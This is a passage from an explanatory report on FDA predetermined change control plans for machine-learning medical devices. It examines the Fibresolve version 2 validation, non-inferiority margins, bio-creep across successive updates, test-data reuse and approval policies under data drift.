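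The company must explain how it will keep its developers away from the test data. If it plans to use the same data for several updates, it must also explain how it will stop developers from learning too much from repeated results. The FDA does not set a maximum number of uses or require an outside custodian like the firm that held the results of the IDx-DR trial.

The protocol should describe who the patients are, where their data come from, and how newer data will replace older data as medical practice changes. It should also explain how the company will establish the reference standard, including the number and qualifications of any clinicians who grade images and how they settle disagreements. If the new reference standard differs from the one used for the original authorization, the company should identify the difference, because the two sets of accuracy figures may not be comparable.

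If the plan covers retraining, the company identifies which parts of the software may change. Adjusting the parameters of an existing neural network is a smaller change than adding layers, and the FDA expects a reason for each change to the network's structure. The company also specifies what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of data drift. It should explain how it will limit overfitting, which happens when a model learns details of its training examples that do not hold for new patients.

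The performance evaluation is the most important component, because it determines which versions reach patients. The company chooses the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, because comparing it only with the latest could let small losses in performance add up.

The FDA also asks how the company will make sure a gain in one measure does not cause an unacceptable loss in another. For example, lowering a retinal system's cut-off would raise its sensitivity but lower its specificity.

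In one of the guidance's examples, the maker of an intensive care alarm wants to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device. This margin is the largest loss of performance at which a new version still counts as no worse than the old one. If the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin were two percentage points, a version with 89.5% could pass if the study was large enough to rule out a sensitivity below 88%. That version would detect slightly fewer emergencies. Fewer false alarms may well be worth that loss, but when the FDA authorizes the plan, it decides how much sensitivity the maker can give up.

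Several of the FDA's questions concern errors that a simple accuracy figure would hide. The FDA asks whether mistakes in the reference standard are independent of the device's mistakes. If expert graders and the software both overlook the same faint hemorrhages, the software's misses will count as correct answers, and the software will look better than it is. The FDA also asks whether the company will include every participant in its main analysis or leave out those whose tests did not follow the study's rules. The company should also consider whether stored data are enough or whether real users need to try the new version.

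If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and not make the change. It may test again only if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to specific aspects of the plan. A batch of mislabeled test images might be such a cause.

The exception is reasonable, but the company decides whether it applies. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company can run a second independent test after a failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to almost 10%. Auditors should therefore examine the company's failed tests as carefully as its successful ones.

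Update procedures describe how the company will install the new version, check that it works with other equipment, and deal with customers who still use the old one. The company should also describe how it will monitor the device afterwards, including how it will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients. The FDA also asks whether the company has a way to return devices to the previous version if necessary. Being able to do so is especially useful for software, because a company can often reverse a bad update much faster than it could replace a faulty physical part.

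### How changes can affect each other

The third part, the Impact Assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests control those risks, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of making all the changes.

Suppose the maker of a retinal system plans to retrain its model and to support a handheld camera. It tests the retrained model on photographs from the original camera, and the original model on photographs from the handheld camera. Both changes pass, but neither test shows how the retrained model performs on handheld photographs, the combination clinics will use. The Impact Assessment should identify this gap, and the protocol should include a test of the two changes together.

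Three optional changes can produce seven different modified devices, and ten can produce 1,023. No company could test every combination from a long list, which is a good practical reason to keep a plan short.

### The decision before release

In the December 2024 text, the FDA sets out a sequence of decisions for a company with an authorized plan:

1. Check whether the Description of Modifications lists the change.
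2. If it does, check whether the company has built and tested the change as the Modification Protocol requires.
3. If the answer to both is yes, document the change and release it without a new submission.
4. If the plan does not list the change, apply the ordinary rule. A minor change may still not need a submission.
5. If the plan lists the change but the company did not follow the protocol, expect to file. Changes in a plan are ones that would normally need a submission anyway.

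When a change is inconsistent with the plan, the company should also check the Impact Assessment to see whether the change affects the risks of the remaining plan. The company makes all these judgments itself but can consult the FDA, which strongly encourages it to do so before treating a departure from the plan as insignificant.

One of the FDA's hypothetical products recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then programs into the machine. The company plans to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, because it had too little data on them at first. The new version is for specific sites, and its recommendations on how much air to deliver must vary by no more than a stated percentage.

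In the scenario that passes, the company collects new clinical data and retrains the model. It tests the recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, as the protocol requires, and the results meet the criteria. The company then updates the labeling and releases the new version at the relevant sites without a new submission.

In the scenario that falls outside the plan, the company makes the same change but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It then needs a new submission because the FDA never agreed to a test using that standard, even though the plan lists the change and the results might look just as good.

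Changing the reference standard can greatly change a test result. The IDx-DR trial showed that photographs miss much of the macular swelling that OCT scans detect. If the maker of a retinal system tested an update against photographs instead of OCT scans, the software could appear more sensitive without having improved.

The rule also applies to unplanned improvements. In another example, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the shoulder is already authorized for adults and children. The manufacturer retrains it and wants to advertise better performance in a group of children. The change plan did not list that change, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

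### What users should learn about changes

The FDA recommends that the labeling tell users the device uses machine learning and has an authorized change plan. Users should know that they may have to install updates, which may affect the device's performance, inputs or use. After a change, the labeling should describe what the company changed and how, the relevant data and evidence, and the device's current performance. A version history or new instructions could provide some of this information.

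The company should not describe planned changes in the labeling as if they were already available, because that could mislead users. The public summary of the FDA's decision should describe the planned changes, the tests for each one, and the performance it must reach, though companies can leave out trade secrets.

In the guidance, the FDA asks whether users will be able to read the new labeling before an update or decline the update, but it does not require either. A hospital that has checked one version on its own patients might have good reason to postpone the next until it can repeat the check. But if many customers decline an update that corrects a dangerous fault, the faulty version stays in use.

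The FDA also asks whether the company will run a new version on stored data from earlier patients and tell patients or users about important differences. It leaves the company to propose an answer. Suppose an autonomous retinal system gave a patient a negative result last month, and its new version would flag the same photographs. Contacting the patient could lead to earlier treatment. But the company or clinic would have to keep the photographs, and a less specific version could lead clinics to call back many patients unnecessarily.

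### When the plan itself needs a new submission

The FDA expects that changing a plan will generally require a new submission, because the plan determines which versions can reach patients and changing it will usually have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness. This applies to the tests and the Impact Assessment as well as the list of changes, so a company whose new model fails a test generally cannot relax that test without a new submission.

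The submission should include the whole revised plan and a summary of the differences, with tracked changes if practicable. If the device is otherwise almost the same, the FDA will focus on the plan. Caption Health's September 2020 filing, for example, revised its plan and left the software identical. For some 510(k) devices, a company may be able to file a "special 510(k)", which is for changes to its own device that it can evaluate with well-established methods.

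A plan also applies to a particular authorized version of a device. According to the FDA, a device will generally have only one plan, which the company can revise through later submissions. If the company files for a change outside the plan, it must include a proposed plan for the modified device and wait for authorization before using that plan. A plan can therefore save a company some submissions, but the company must still file one for each major change it did not foresee.

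The FDA expects to negotiate plans with companies during its review. If a company cannot resolve the agency's remaining concerns, it can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may then authorize the device without one. This could explain why some devices have no plan even though their manufacturers wanted one.

### Moving from assistive to autonomous use

The December 2024 text has no rule or example that directly addresses removing a clinician from a diagnosis. The closest example is an updated version of the skin-lesion app from 2019, now for primary care providers. As in 2019, the FDA concludes that a version for patients needs a new submission because the plan did not cover it. This leaves open whether a plan could have included patient use from the start.

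Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. If the FDA treats assistive and autonomous use as different intended uses, a company cannot use a plan to move from one to the other, however demanding the plan's tests are. This conclusion is an inference from the intended-use requirement.

The main uncertainty is which small increases in autonomy the FDA would allow in a plan. In the 2019 feeding-tube example, a plan could allow software to alert nurses before a radiologist had read the X-ray. In the December 2024 version, the plan covers only better sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines. The FDA does not explain why it removed the nurse alerts. It may have wanted a simpler example or become less willing to approve such a step in advance. None of the planned changes in the later examples reduces a clinician's role in the decision.

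A plan could still help a company prepare for autonomous use. The company could retrain an assistive program under its plan, without a new submission for each update, until the program was accurate enough to work alone. It would still need the FDA's permission for autonomous use, and would file for it with evidence of the program's accuracy without a clinician.

An assistive program may also become more autonomous in practice if clinicians check its results less as it improves. A plan that tests only the algorithm's accuracy would not detect this.

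The guidance does not rule out a change plan for a device that is already autonomous. The maker of a retinal system could propose retraining its algorithm to detect the same disease more accurately, or adding cameras. Detecting glaucoma as well would probably fall outside the plan because it would change what the device is for. The FDA would have good reason to demand more than tests on stored photographs, because such tests can overstate how well the system performs in a clinic.

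## Fibresolve version 2, a change made under a plan

The 2025 guidance lets each company and its FDA reviewers set the pass marks, so outsiders can judge how strict a plan is only when a company publishes a test. In July 2026, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues published one such test, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, which compared two versions of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans. Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed the second version under a change plan. Fibresolve is assistive, so a doctor could still catch a mistake made by the new version.

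### The disease and the device

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is progressive scarring of the lungs with no single known cause. *Cost-effectiveness of novel diagnostic tools for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* gives a median survival of 3.8 years. Drugs can slow the loss of lung function but do not cure the disease.

IPF is one of more than 200 interstitial lung diseases and is hard to tell apart from the others. Lung specialists, radiologists and often pathologists settle hard cases in a multidisciplinary discussion. If the CT scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical lung biopsy, which can cause serious complications or death. A wrong diagnosis of IPF is dangerous too, because the patient may have a different, curable disease.

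A hospital sends Fibresolve a CT scan, and the software returns one of two results, "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". An inconclusive result does not rule out IPF. Only clinicians qualified to treat interstitial lung disease may use the results, and they must consider the patient's history and other tests as well. The label also restricts the software to scans with slices at most 3 mm thick.

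### How the FDA judged version 1

*A Machine Learning System to Indicate Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Non-Invasively* (Ahmad, Mooney and colleagues, 2024) reports PUFAIR, a test of version 1 on the records of 300 patients from two US centers, 83 of whom had IPF. The reference standard was the conclusion of a multidisciplinary discussion, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of patients. Version 1 analyzed only each patient's first CT scan. A panel of five experts saw the scan and the rest of the patient's chart, except for biopsy results.

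Version 1 flagged 34 of the 83 patients with IPF, a sensitivity of 41.0%, while the panel identified 13.3%. Specificity was 86.6% for version 1 and 96.3% for the panel.

The FDA granted the De Novo request on January 12, 2024, but its reasons were unusually critical (FDA, 2024). In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency disagreed with the study's main goals. IMVARIA had compared the software's sensitivity with that of a cautious panel and its specificity with a fixed value of 80%, and both choices favored the software. The FDA found only "a small probable benefit", with a high level of uncertainty.

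The agency also doubted that the results would hold for modern equipment, because the scans and diagnoses dated from 2005 to 2018. It required a study, after the device's release, of how it performs on modern scans. No results from that study have appeared in the public record. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database*, which covers studies ordered under one section of the device law, doesn't list Fibresolve among its active orders, although the agency may track the study elsewhere.

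### What the plan allowed

FDA records suggest that the agency authorized the change plan after the De Novo grant. The De Novo summary doesn't mention a plan, and a 510(k) summary for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" describes the plan as an update to the original device. According to the FDA database, the agency received the 510(k), K252041, on June 30, 2025 and cleared it on November 7, 130 days later. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, however, write that the FDA authorized the plan as part of the De Novo grant.

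The FDA clearance covers three kinds of change. Version 2 makes two of them at once.

| Change the plan allows | What version 2 does |
|---|---|
| A different model architecture | Adds a vision transformer to the original network |
| New training data | Nothing: IMVARIA used the same group of patients as for version 1 |
| Additional inputs, while keeping the CT scan | Adds age, sex and forced vital capacity |

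The original model is a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighboring areas of the scan. Version 2 combines that network's output with the output of a vision transformer to produce one result. The transformer divides the scan into patches and weighs the relationships among all of them, which may suit a disease whose signs are spread through the lungs. If a patient's age, sex or forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath, is missing, the software uses version 1 alone.

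The change fits the public description of the plan well. The clearance names age, sex and lung-function tests as possible inputs. To allow them, IMVARIA changed the indications for use from stating that the input "is" a CT scan to stating that it "must include" one. The disease, patients and users stayed the same.

But the public description puts no limit on how different a new architecture may be, so a company could replace the whole network and still be making a listed change. The full plan may be narrower. If it isn't, nearly all the protection has to come from the tests.

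### The test and its results

IMVARIA ran both versions on the 300 PUFAIR patients. Version 2 had to do three things:

- show a sensitivity above 30%
- show a specificity above 80%
- be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% (31.0% to 51.7%) | 44.6% (34.4% to 55.3%) |
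| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% (81.5% to 90.5%) | 88.0% (83.0% to 91.7%) |
| Sensitivity, 137 thin-slice patients | 55.0% (39.8% to 69.3%) | 57.5% (42.2% to 71.5%) |
| Specificity, 137 thin-slice patients | 82.5% (73.7% to 88.8%) | 84.5% (76.0% to 90.4%) |

Version 2 found 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, three more than version 1, and gave 26 false positives instead of 29. In the thin-slice group, it found one more patient with IPF and gave two fewer false positives than version 1. Even in that group, 15 of its 38 positive results were wrong, so doctors still have many false positives to catch.

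All of the difference comes from the 271 patients whose FVC was on record. The other 29 got a version 1 result by design.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues see the most clinical value in 124 patients with thin-slice scans whom the experts had not diagnosed with IPF on noninvasive evidence alone. Version 2 flagged 18 of the 32 who had the disease (56.2%), one more than version 1. They compare this favorably with a yield of 36.1% reported for a less invasive kind of biopsy. The comparison is generous to the software, because 12 of the 30 people version 2 flagged in this group did not have IPF, and a biopsy gives doctors tissue to examine.

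### Why version 2 passed without a proven improvement

A non-inferiority test requires only that the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. The estimated gain in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The interval rules out a loss of 10 points, so version 2 passed. It also includes zero, so the gain may be due to chance. The estimated gain in specificity was 1.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7.

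These intervals are much narrower than those for either version alone, because both versions read the same scans, as in Eyenuk's comparison of two versions of EyeArt. This paired design lets a company detect a large loss with only 83 diseased patients.

The two versions gave different results for ten of the 300 people. The published totals imply that version 2 was correct for eight of the ten and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence suggests an improvement but does not meet the usual 5% standard.

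The paper instead reports a p value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, which makes the versions look indistinguishable. That value is consistent with comparing how many people each version flagged. Both flagged 63, so that comparison could not have detected a difference in accuracy.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains were modest and not statistically significant, but conclude that the additional patient data "was shown to enhance performance", a stronger claim than their results support. Even if the gains are real, they could have come from the transformer, the three variables or both, since IMVARIA added them at the same time. The paper notes that measuring each variable's contribution would have required building models outside the scope of the plan.

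### A margin of 10 points

Version 1 had a sensitivity of 41%, so a new version with a true sensitivity of just over 31% would count as no worse, even though it would find about a quarter fewer patients.

The change protocol set the margin in advance. According to the paper, IMVARIA anchored it to the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which for sensitivity was 31.0%, 10 points below the estimate. For specificity, the lower end was 81.5%, so the same reasoning would have produced a margin of about five points, but IMVARIA used 10 there as well. The width of a confidence interval also depends on how many patients were in the study, not on how many missed diagnoses are acceptable. If PUFAIR had been four times as large, the interval for sensitivity would have been about half as wide, and the margin would have been about five points.

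The margin added little to the fixed thresholds. A 10-point loss of specificity would leave 76.6%, which the 80% threshold already excludes. For sensitivity, the margin excludes anything below 31%, one point above the 30% threshold.

The sensitivity threshold was harder to meet than the margin, but only because the sample was small. By a rough calculation, version 2 would still have met the margin if it had missed four of the 34 patients version 1 found and found no new ones. But to show a sensitivity above 30% at the 5% level, it had to find at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients. With 1,000 IPF patients, a version with a sensitivity of 34% could pass both tests.

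The origin of the 30% threshold is unclear. The paper describes the thresholds as those set for the original device, but Ahmad and colleagues list no such figure. Their goal for sensitivity was to match or beat the expert panel. Version 2 could have met that goal while finding far fewer patients than version 1.

Another weakness is that 163 of the 300 patients in PUFAIR had scans with slices thicker than 3 mm, which the label does not allow. The paper gives a non-inferiority result only for all 300. The two versions disagreed on only seven of the other 137 patients, so version 2 would probably have met the non-inferiority margin for that group too. But the confidence interval for its specificity in that group extends down to 76.0%, so the study doesn't show that specificity exceeds 80% on scans the label allows. The FDA pointed out the same problem with version 1 in 2024.

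### The same patients again

Neither version was trained on the PUFAIR patients, so version 2 could not have memorized them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than commissioning a new clinical study for each revision. They are right when the question is as narrow as whether the new version does worse than the old one on these scans.

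IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had performed on this cohort and where it had failed, which is the same problem as with the reused retinal trials. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues examined version 1's errors and found that the IPF patients it missed had better lung function than those it caught, with a median FVC of 64.5% of the predicted value against 54.0%. Version 2 then added FVC as an input. The error analysis may not have influenced that decision, since FVC is an obvious choice for any model of this disease.

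Both versions had a sensitivity of just 11.8% among people whose FVC was above 75% of the predicted value, so FVC did not improve detection in the patients IMVARIA may have hoped it would help.

Reusing the test data once is unlikely to have distorted the comparison much, and the next section covers repeated reuse. The age of the scans matters more. The FDA had doubted whether scans from 2005 to 2018 could show how version 1 performs on modern equipment. IMVARIA tested version 2 on the same scans, although version 2 contains a new network that may respond differently to modern ones.

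The paper lists the reuse of the cohort as its first limitation and describes the study as a paired validation of the update, not a new external one. Its other stated limitations are small subgroups, low sensitivity in patients with normal lung function, and missing clinical variables.

Three of the paper's five authors, Kalra, Muelly and Reicher, work for IMVARIA, and the FDA filing lists Reicher as the company's chief executive. Companies usually run such tests themselves, and the paper reports some unflattering results, including the 11.8%. But it doesn't describe an outside firm holding the software and its outputs, as one did in the IDx-DR trial. The architecture and training details are proprietary, and the results for individual patients are available only on request. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, as above, but can't rerun the test.

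### What the FDA saw, and when

Before clearing the plan, the FDA reviewed the three kinds of change, the methods for building and testing them, and IMVARIA's assessment of the benefits and risks. If the margin was in the protocol, as the paper states, the agency accepted it when it cleared the plan. The public summary includes a commitment to "non-inferior absolute performance" but gives neither the margin nor the thresholds. Doctors and patients could learn them only because IMVARIA chose to publish them.

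IMVARIA did not have to send the FDA version 2 or its test results before releasing it, and nothing in the public record indicates that the agency has reviewed them since.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that, before change plans, such improvements could take years to reach patients. The four reviews of changed retinal systems took 196 days on average, so most of a years-long delay would have to come from something other than review, such as a new clinical study. IMVARIA also spent 130 days obtaining the plan. If it had filed for version 2 directly, it might have waited about as long, so the plan will save review time mainly on later versions.

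Version 1 used only the scan, so doctors could treat its result as separate from the patient's age, sex and lung function. Version 2 already uses that information, so doctors who weigh it again may count the same evidence twice. The accuracy figures can't show whether this happens, but a review of version 2 itself might have raised the question. Under the plan, the report should display the inputs that contributed to the result, which would help. The paper does not describe that display or any test of version 2 with doctors.

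It is also uncertain whether any doctor is using version 2 yet. The paper recommends it as the primary model but gives no release date. The FDA's device registry entry, *Fibresolve (G86311)* (2026), lists version 1.0 as the one on sale, but it dates from April, three months before the paper appeared.

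## What happens to accuracy when many changes are approved in a row

Version 2 of Fibresolve could be up to 10 percentage points worse than version 1 and still meet the plan's standard for being no worse. The same plan could cover versions 3 and 4. If each version may be slightly worse than the last, a series of updates can pass every test and still leave doctors with a much less accurate product. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug can be approved for being not much worse than an existing one and then become the comparison for the next.

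### How small permitted losses add up

A new version passes a non-inferiority test if the confidence interval for the difference between the versions rules out a loss as large as the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points of sensitivity and the test's error rate is 5%. A version that is really 2 points worse then has a 5% chance of passing. A version that is 1 point worse can pass much more often, and the rule allows this because the loss is smaller than the margin.

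Suppose an autonomous retinal system starts with a sensitivity of 87%, and its maker releases five updates, each with a margin of 2 points. The table shows how low the true sensitivity could fall even if every test result were correct.

| Update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 83% | 85% |
| 3 | 81% | 85% |
| 4 | 79% | 85% |
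| 5 | 77% | 85% |

Of every 100 people with the disease, the original version of the product misses 13. After five updates, the product could miss 23 if the company compared each update only with the previous version. If the company compared every update with the original, the product would miss at most 15.

The full 10-point loss is unlikely, because a version that loses nearly the whole margin will usually fail. Smaller losses are more realistic. Suppose each update lowers the true sensitivity by 1 point, and the company tests it on 1,900 people with the disease, where the old and new versions disagree on 3% of them. By a rough calculation, each update has about an 80% chance of passing when compared with its predecessor, and five passes bring the sensitivity down to 82%. If updates were compared with the original instead, the second would be 2 points worse and have only a 5% chance of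 passing.

A small test with a narrow margin gives more protection. With 198 diseased patients, as in the IDx-DR trial, and the same rate of disagreement, a new version would pass only if it did at least as well as the old one in the sample. But such a test would reject many harmless updates, so a company with few test patients has a reason to ask for a wide margin.

Bio-creep can also happen without a change plan. Under the ordinary rule, each new clearance sets a new baseline, and a competitor can choose an older, less sensitive product as its predicate. Change plans make the problem more pressing because they make updates quicker and cheaper.

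### Wrong approvals by luck

A product can also get worse because an unacceptable version passes by chance. If each unacceptable version has a probability α of passing, and a company tests k of them on independent data, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − α)^k

If each test has a 5% false-positive rate (α = 0.05) and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, for 10 tests and 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, for 20. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula to show that testing each update at a fixed error rate gives no lasting protection, because this probability approaches one as updates accumulate.

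The formula counts only unacceptable versions, so if a competent company tests 20 updates and two are unacceptable, the chance of approving at least one of those two is about 10%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, the total chance of a wrong approval stays below 5%. But each test then needs about twice as many patients to have the same 80% chance of passing a good version. The company must also know in advance how many updates it will test.

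### Policies for approving a stream of updates

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep and chance errors together. They were responding to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which proposed change protocols without specifying their designs. They treated a protocol as an automatic procedure that uses hypothesis tests to decide whether to approve each proposed version in turn. They assumed that the company may propose any model, including a worse one, and may learn from earlier decisions.

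In one proposed framework, a new version is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. This rule does not prevent bio-creep, the gradual loss of accuracy over a series of approved changes. In one simulation, the non-inferiority margin was 5 points, and each new version lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Every version was acceptable compared with the one before, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower.

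Researchers compared four simple policies for approving changes: keep the original, approve everything, test each version against the latest approved one, and test each version against the original. They also designed two policies that each limit a different error rate over time.

An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. A version that is slightly worse than its predecessor but much worse than an earlier version therefore counts as bad. The error rate, called the **bad approval count**, is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, such as the last 15 rounds. If that number is at most 0.2, the chance of any bad approval in the window is at most 20%.

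**Bad approval and benchmark ratios** allow a company more errors if it is making real progress. A benchmark is an approved version that tested better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the others, with no margin allowed.

Bad approval ratio = bad approvals ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)

Bad benchmark ratio = wrongly chosen benchmarks ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)

If the formula divided by the number of approvals instead, a company could lower the ratio by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions. For each ratio, the policy limits the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator.

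Both policies treat the permitted error as a budget. In the simulations, the budget for the bad approval count was 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, so a company that tested ten versions in that time could give each test an error rate of 2%. A test's share returns to the budget once the test leaves the window. Under the ratio policy, the budget also grows with each new benchmark. A new version must pass against the approved versions from oldest to newest, and testing stops at the first failure, so the extra comparisons use no extra budget.

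The table gives results for sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs of each simulation. The last column shows the average over the whole period, so policies that approve good updates early score higher.

| Policy | Versions gradually get worse (final) | Versions improve, then alternate (final) | Steady retraining on more data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
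| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit the ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When the proposed versions gradually got worse, comparing each one with the latest approved version let both sensitivity and specificity fall by about seven percentage points. Comparing each one with the original prevented most of that loss, but it did poorly when the versions first improved and then fluctuated. The original's sensitivity was only about 70%, so versions that had lost much of an earlier gain could still pass. The two policies with error limits did well in both cases.

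They were slower to approve good updates. With steady retraining, average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower than under the policy of comparing with the latest version, and almost ten points lower than if the company had released every update at once. Still, it was 25 points higher than if the company had never updated the model, and by the end all the policies that allowed updates had reached about 95%. (For a simulation with large improvements, the paper's text reports a four-point gap between the final versions under two of the policies, but its table shows almost none.)

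These simulations assume that the patients stay the same and that the company can find out who has the disease. The limits were much less effective when Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time. Updates that were worse on average looked better at particular moments, and the policy that limits bad approvals approved some of them. Average sensitivity under that policy was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original version.

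Even if the patient population stayed the same, no policy could limit errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. The researchers suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy deciding on updates in between. A change plan that expired after a set period would work similarly.

### Testing on the same patients again

Each test under the 2019 policies uses new data, but Digital Diagnostics, Eyenuk and IMVARIA all reused old test data for their updates. When developers reuse test data repeatedly, they can end up fitting their changes to the test patients.

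In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) show how badly accuracy can suffer when many changes are approved in a row. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. They simulated a developer who starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse, and who tests 50 changes on the same 100 patients. The developer makes small changes to parts of the model that should have no effect and, whenever a change passes, moves further in the same direction.

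With an error rate of 10% for each test and no correction, the developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75% of the runs. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it. By the end, the AUC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This developer was trying to overfit, so the simulation is close to a worst case.

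The researchers' first remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed, because a developer who doesn't see the score has much less to learn from. Since each test has two possible outcomes, statisticians can also count every test the developer could reach. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, and dividing the permitted error equally among them would leave almost nothing for each.

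The team therefore recycles the budget by giving a version's share to later tests when that version passes. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, which tend to make many of the same mistakes. In their most effective method, the developer writes down an exact updating procedure in advance, and the correction shrinks the more closely the real updates match those the procedure would have produced.

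In a test of these methods, a developer honestly retrained a model over 15 rounds, with 800 test patients. Each method kept the chance of any bad approval to 10%. Dividing this error budget equally produced an average of two approvals, compared with 4.5 when it was recycled and 5.5 with the most effective method. The final AUC was 0.75 under equal division and 0.80 under the most effective method.

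A company with a change plan has already described how it will retrain its model, so it could probably write down such a procedure with little extra work. Accepting only a pass or fail result would be harder, because engineers want to know which patients a model got wrong. Under this method, they would not see the kind of detail in IMVARIA's published analysis of Fibresolve's errors.

Sun and colleagues avoid reusing data. They study AI programs that carry out statistical analyses, such as deciding whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active substance as the original. The programs are allowed to falsely claim equivalence at most 5% of the time. For each proposed update, the researchers freeze the new version, simulate new data, and compare the version with a fixed reference analysis.

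The error budget can cover any number of updates. It allows a 0.5% chance of ever releasing a version that makes too many errors, reserves a fifth of that for checking the reference analysis, and divides the rest so that update number r gets a share proportional to 1/r². The first update gets about 0.24%, the second 0.06% and the tenth 0.002%. However many updates follow, the shares never add up to more than the total.

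In each of 20 runs of the drug example, a language model proposed ten updates. Checking updates against a fixed set of stored test cases let through versions with an error rate above 5% in four runs. The new method let through none in the conditions it simulated, and the final versions kept 82% of the statistical power of an ideal rule. In a few conditions outside the simulations, error rates reached 5.8%. The stored cases worked well in a second example, about online shopping experiments, because they happened to cover the conditions in which the bad updates failed.

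Sun and colleagues suggest using their method under change plans, but this would be hard for most diagnostic devices. Researchers can simulate as many drug studies as they want, while the maker of a retinal system needs photographs of real eyes and reliable diagnoses. IDx had to enroll 900 people to get usable results for 198 with the disease.

Researchers working on self-modifying AI systems use similar budgets. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) limits the chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the system, and describes a trade-off among wrong approvals, missed improvements and the resources needed for testing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes how such limits can block useful updates, and uses a language model to help give promising candidates a larger share of the budget. Its experiments cover question answering and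 programming, so they provide little evidence about how many patients a medical version would need.

### The cost of refusing updates

A regulator could prevent bio-creep by allowing no updates, but an unchanged model can also lose accuracy. If data drift lowers a retinal system's sensitivity by 1 percentage point a year, sensitivity falls from 87% to 82% in five years, the same loss as from five updates that each lower it by 1 point.

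In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), González, Fuchs and colleagues argue that slow and expensive re-approval has kept obsolete models in use. They cite a finding that companies had reported updating only 2% of FDA-authorized AI devices with new data. The real share could be higher, since some companies may have updated their products without reporting it.

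Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, measured drift in two real datasets. The first held the records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019. A model that predicted deaths in the hospital started with an average error score of 0.08, which rose to 0.10 over the ten years if the model was never updated. Releasing a retrained model every quarter without any check gave an average score of 0.075. The second dataset held Yelp reviews, and a model predicted the number of stars from the text. Without updates, its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15.

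In the hospital data, then, approving everything was the best policy, though Feng considers it too risky to use in practice. The best policy depends on how fast the data shift and how good the company's updates are, and nobody knows either in advance. Feng's method therefore learns which policy to follow:

1. It starts with several policies, from never approving an update to approving every one immediately.
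2. After each round, it checks how well each policy would have done on the latest patients.
3. It gives more weight to the policies that did well, and combines the versions they favor.
4. It may also decline to make a prediction, at a fixed cost, for instance by referring the patient to a doctor.

The option to decline makes a guarantee possible. Whatever updates the company proposes, the average loss stays below the loss assigned to declining plus a margin, provided the data don't shift faster than a stated limit. In all four simulated settings, the version that searched among 12 policies did about as well as the best single policy or better. It declined more often when the data shifted unfavorably than when they were stable.

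The guarantee has several weaknesses for medical use. It covers the average over the whole period, so good months can offset a very bad one. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the penalty for declining, which is generous. The method tracks only one measure of accuracy, and it needs reliable diagnoses for a representative sample of patients in every round. It also declines partly at random, so one patient might get a result while another with identical data gets a referral.

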